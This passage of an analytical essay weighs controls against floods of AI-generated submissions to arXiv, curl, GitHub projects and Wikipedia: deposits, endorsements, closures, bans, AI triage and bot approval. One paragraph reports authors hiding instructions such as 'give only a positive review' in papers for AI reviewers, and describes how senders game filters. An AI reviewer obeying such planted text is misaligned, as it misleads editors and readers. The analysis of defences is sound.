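If a programme pays $500 for a valid report, and a spammer's reports cost $0.50 each and succeed 5% of the time, each report earns the spammer $24.50 on average without a deposit. If the spammer forfeits a deposit on the 95% of reports that fail, the break-even deposit is $24.50 / 0.95, or about $25.79, so a deposit of $26 is enough to make spamming unprofitable.

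A reporter who is right 90% of the time would forfeit the $26 deposit on one report in ten, an average loss of $2.60 per report against an average reward of $450. The deposit would have to reach about $4,500 before this reporter had no reason to submit.

Deposits therefore deter bad submissions but barely reduce an excess of good ones. In the earlier example of 500 correct reports in one week, the project would return every deposit and still need five weeks to read them all. A non-refundable fee would discourage some of the 500. In the earlier queueing example, when submissions arrived at a rate of nine a week, one more cost the other senders $45 in waiting. A $45 fee would make its sender take that into account, but it would also make volunteers pay $45 to help the project.

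A project that requires a deposit must also decide which reports forfeit it. In the spring of 2026, 15–16% of reports to curl identified vulnerabilities and about 43% identified ordinary bugs. At those rates, a project that refunded deposits only for vulnerabilities would keep them for about 84% of reports, half of which would have identified a real bug. If it also refunded deposits for ordinary bugs, it would keep them for about 42% of reports. The second rule seems much fairer, but it gives people no reason to stop presenting ordinary bugs as security flaws.

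Beginners lose most under either rule. A beginner who is right 60% of the time forfeits $10.40 per report on average, four times as much as the expert. A $26 deposit may be trivial for a security company but several days' pay for a student in a low-wage country. If the project keeps the forfeited money, senders may suspect it of rejecting reports for profit. It could avoid that suspicion by giving the money to a charity it doesn't control.

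A faulty agent doesn't weigh its expected gain, but a required deposit can still stop it by using up its money. Submitting 3,600 copies at $26 each would require $93,600 in deposits. With a prepaid balance of $52, the loop would stop after two copies, unless the account refills automatically.

Platforms could require deposits only for appeals. In a forum discussion of arXiv's rules, a commenter called naasking proposed that authors who appeal a rejection should make a donation, which they get back only if they win. Most honest authors would never have to pay, but people who submit bad papers would still get a first reading for free.

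### Endorsement and vouching

Platforms can also ask someone they already trust to vouch for a newcomer. Until 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv could qualify with an email address from a recognised university or research institution. Since then, they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. People who have already posted in the same section are exempt. Library Learning Space quotes Ralph Wijers, then chair of arXiv's editorial council, as saying that the rule was mostly meant to discourage very junior, unskilled people from sending in "some rubbish".

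Such a rule can raise the share of sound papers and still turn good authors away. Suppose 1,000 newcomers want to submit, and 300 of them have sound papers. If 80% of those 300 find an endorser, and 20% of the other 700 do, the platform admits 240 sound papers and 140 poor ones. The share of sound papers rises from 30% to 63%, but 60 people with sound papers can't submit. They are likely the ones with the fewest contacts, such as independent researchers or students at universities where nobody in their field uses arXiv.

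An endorsement also doesn't limit how much someone submits afterwards. arXiv's monthly total passed 30,000 for the first time in March, two months after the new rule, and 40,000 in September. The rule may have kept out many poor papers, but established authors could still submit as many as they liked until moderators intervened. By October arXiv was using both controls, which reinforce each other because a paper mill that needs 25 submitters now has to get 25 people endorsed.

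Software projects have begun to use similar systems. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released one called Vouch in February 2026. A project keeps a list of people its maintainers have vouched for, and software can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Maintainers can also denounce someone, which blocks them, and projects can use each other's lists.

To get onto such a list, a newcomer typically has to introduce themselves and explain what they want to change. An introduction takes less work to read than a 2,000-line pull request, but an agent can write a convincing one too. The requirement also adds work for people who only want to fix one small mistake, and many of them will probably leave it alone.

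Sharing lists saves newcomers from starting again at each project, but it also makes a good reputation more valuable to an attacker. If one of the projects that merged Kai Gritun's changes had vouched for the account, and ten others had relied on its judgement, the account would have gained access to all eleven. A shared list is safer when it lets someone submit work for review without making the review less strict.

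### Closing to outsiders

The owners of a GitHub repository can disable pull requests altogether or restrict them to collaborators, people with write access to the project. Either setting stops retry loops, spam and excess good work before a maintainer has to open anything. Outsiders can still copy the public code and change their own version, but they can't submit their changes to the project in a pull request.

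The drawing software company tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outside contributors. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, described a surge of AI-generated contributions from people who understood little of the code and seldom stayed to discuss their changes. He also questioned how much an outsider's code is worth when the team can have an AI tool write it. Ruiz later wrote that he had contributed to the problem by using an AI tool to turn brief notes into public bug reports. The reports were poor, and outsiders fed them to their own AI tools.

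Closing a project to outside contributions saves the team time only if reviewing them takes longer than the good ones save. If reviewing 100 outside pull requests takes 100 hours, and 15 of them each save the team five hours, the total saving is 75 hours and the project would do better to close. If each of the 15 saves eight hours, the total is 120 hours and the project would lose 20 hours by closing. This calculation leaves out future maintainers, because closing also turns away people who would have sent a clumsy first change this year and run a part of the project in five years.

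Closing one channel can also move submissions to another. An agent that can't open a pull request may put the same code in a bug report or an email. The project then has to close those channels too, or tell people which submissions it still wants. Outsiders who could describe a bug clearly but not change the code lost nothing under tldraw's rule, because the company still welcomed bug reports and discussion.

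arXiv has made narrower closures. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. These are easy to generate because they need no new experiment, but the rule also catches a specialist who has written a careful survey and would like to share it before a journal has read it.

Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has also required an English version of every paper. Physics Today reports that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within weeks, a record for arXiv. Wijers said that moderators can't judge whether a paper is suitable if they can't read it. The rule shifts work from moderators to authors who write in other languages. These authors can use an AI model to translate, but they are responsible for its mistakes and may not know English well enough to spot them.

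### arXiv's one-year ban

arXiv punishes some mistakes of that kind. On 14 May 2026 Dietterich announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model had written. His examples, which 404 Media reproduces, include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a summary. Authors can still use AI if they check its work.

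Before arXiv bans a paper's authors, a moderator has to flag the paper and a section chair has to confirm the evidence, according to ETV Bharat (2026). The authors can appeal. arXiv can't leave the decision to a detector because even an accurate one would flag too many papers wrongly. If 2,000 of 40,000 papers a month contained unchecked AI text, a detector that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 1,800 papers correctly and 380 wrongly, so more than one in six flags would be wrong. With four authors per paper, automatic bans would hit about 1,500 innocent people a month.

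A reference to a nonexistent paper is much better evidence, because anyone can search for the paper. The section chair still has to rule out a misspelt title or a wrong year. Because the ban requires such clear proof, it mainly catches careless operators. Others can avoid the ban by having an agent look up every reference and delete every stray remark, which may not improve the paper.

The ban may also be too much work to enforce. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites an estimate that arXiv posts thousands of papers with invented references every year. Each ban requires a decision and perhaps an appeal. He warns that if arXiv pursues only a few cases, authors have little reason to change. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin still welcomes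 the ban, because science has many rules and few ways to enforce them.

The penalty applies to all of a paper's authors, which is hard on people who trusted a colleague. If each of 50 authors has a 0.5% chance of leaving in an invented reference, the chance that at least one does is 22% (1 − 0.995^50). ScienceAlert's *'AI Slop' Is Flooding Science Publishing* (2026) argues that banning dozens or hundreds of people for one person's mistake seems harsh.

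arXiv has since described some exceptions. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that it wouldn't suspend a collaboration of thousands, but would ask the collaboration to identify and discipline the member responsible. People whose names someone added without their consent aren't held jointly responsible either. A junior researcher on a paper with six authors has no such protection, and may have had no say over the other sections.

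It is less clear how long the consequences last. Dietterich said that after the one-year ban, an author's papers must pass peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept them. The blogger luispedro objected that a junior author could then never again be a normal co-author on a preprint. But Sigurðsson says that arXiv requires peer review only in some cases, and typically lifts the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers. Publishing that many could still take a working scientist two or three years, while a paper mill may only need to find another submitter.

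The threat of a ban can't prevent a retry loop that nobody knows about, though suspending the account does stop it. Bans also don't help when a platform gets too many good submissions, because the submitters have done nothing wrong.

### AI-assisted triage

Caps and bans reduce the number of submissions, while better triage gets more value from the reviewers' time. In the earlier triage example, sorting 100 submissions a week by hand left time for only five full reviews, with a total value of 4.9. If software ranked the 100 perfectly and took none of the reviewers' time, they could fully review the best ten, for a total of about 9.5.

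Real tools don't rank perfectly. GPT-5.2's high scores in the study of Nature-family reviews are good evidence that a model can find faults in a paper, but triage also requires ranking papers. Curl's experience suggests that ranking is harder. Of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner reported as vulnerabilities, 91% were real problems of some kind, but only 11% were vulnerabilities.

Even a mediocre filter could help. Suppose ten of 100 submissions are good, and the filter passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest, leaving eight good submissions and 18 weak ones. Reviewers who read ten of those 26 at random would find about three good ones, compared with about one in ten from the original 100. The two good submissions it rejected are lost unless somebody checks the rejections.

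The gain from filtering shrinks if senders can keep trying. A weak submission with a 20% chance of passing has a 67% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts. About 60 of the 90 weak submissions would then pass alongside the eight good ones, and the ten that reviewers read would include only about 1.2 good ones. An agent could make those five attempts in minutes, so filters need a cap on resubmissions. A platform also reveals less about how to pass its filter if it doesn't explain exactly what triggered a rejection, but then honest authors don't learn what to fix.

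Senders can also test submissions on their own copy of the model. Another commenter in the forum discussion where the appeal deposit came up argued that someone can always generate slop that passes a filter built on the same technology. Some authors instead hide instructions for AI reviewers in their papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 such papers on arXiv, with instructions such as to give only a positive review. Platforms can search for hidden text, but it is harder for them to rule out visible sentences written to persuade the model.

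Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv has plenty of possible tools, but testing and deploying them is hard when AI models and authors' habits change so fast that each tool is useful only for a short time. Clarke has had the same trouble with his check at Clarkesworld.

Avasthi would give priority to papers that come with raw data, code and a record of what AI tools did. She argues that honest researchers already have this material and that faking it convincingly for thousands of papers would be much harder. The policy would suit laboratory work well, but a mathematician with a proof and no data would need another route, as would a doctor who can't publish patients' records. An agent that runs its own analyses also produces code and records as it works, so the policy would not reduce a flood of competent papers.

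Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told RMF24 that nobody can go through all the new mathematics papers each day without AI tools to pick out the most valuable. He also said that some AI-written papers are badly explained even when the mathematics may be right. A tool that tested only for correctness would accept those papers, however hard they were to follow. One response is a separate site called Hexagon, which collects AI-generated "pre-preprints" that people still have to verify and understand. A good paper on such a site may go unread for a long time.

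### Wikipedia's rules for bots

Wikipedia dealt with fast automated contributors long before language models. Its English edition requires bot operators to request approval for a specific task, and each bot edits from its own account. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group consider whether the task is useful and whether other editors want it done. They usually ask for a short trial before approving the task.

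A trial usually reveals frequent mistakes but often misses rare ones. If a bot gets 5% of its edits wrong, a trial of 50 edits has a 92% chance of including at least one error. If it gets 1% wrong, the chance is only 39%. At full speed, a bot with that 1% error rate would make dozens of bad edits a day.

The policy also sets speed limits. A bot with a non-urgent task should make about one edit every ten seconds, and one with a more urgent task about one every five. Even the slower rate allows 8,640 edits a day, which would take a person 72 hours to check at 30 seconds each. The limits protect the servers and give editors time to stop a faulty bot, but they don't make it possible to review every edit, so editors have to rely on the approval and the trial.

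These rules apply even when every edit is correct. Bots generally shouldn't make edits that change a page's underlying code but not what readers see. Such an edit is harmless in itself, but it adds an entry to the page's history and can appear on the watchlist of everyone who follows the page. Most other platforms have no rule against work that is correct but not worth the attention it takes.

Requiring approval also lets administrators block an unapproved bot without establishing whether its operator was careless, malicious or trying to help. Honest programmers with useful tasks lose out, since some have to wait for a decision and others give up when they see the process.

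AI agents fit these rules poorly because approval covers a task that the operator can describe in advance. A bot that corrects one kind of broken link keeps doing that task, but an agent told to improve articles chooses a new task every few minutes, so 50 good edits in a trial are little evidence that its later edits will be good. A platform could approve only narrow tasks for agents, which would exclude some useful work but let reviewers know what they were approving.

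### Comparing the controls

The table sets each control against the three causes. Several entries depend on how easily a sender can open another account.

| Control | Retry loop | Deliberate spam | Too much sound work | Honest senders it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per sender | Stops it at the cap | Weak if accounts are cheap | Helps only if a few senders produce most of it | People with several results ready at once |
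| Forfeitable deposit | Stops it when the balance runs out | Strong if the deposit exceeds the expected gain | Almost no effect | Beginners and people with little money |
| Endorsement or vouching | No effect once the account is trusted | Strong against throwaway accounts, weak against patient senders | Little effect on established contributors | Newcomers without contacts |
| Closure to outsiders | Stops it in that channel | Stops it in that channel | Stops it from outsiders | Every outsider |
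| Ban after proof | Ends it but doesn't deter it | Weak if the sender can return under another name | No effect | Co-authors who trusted a colleague |
| AI-assisted triage | Can group reworded copies | Works until senders learn what passes | Puts better work first, but the rest still waits | Authors of good work that the filter misjudges |
| Approval for bots | Slows it and makes it easy to block | Allows a block without proof of intent | Limits both speed and tasks | Operators of useful bots awaiting approval |
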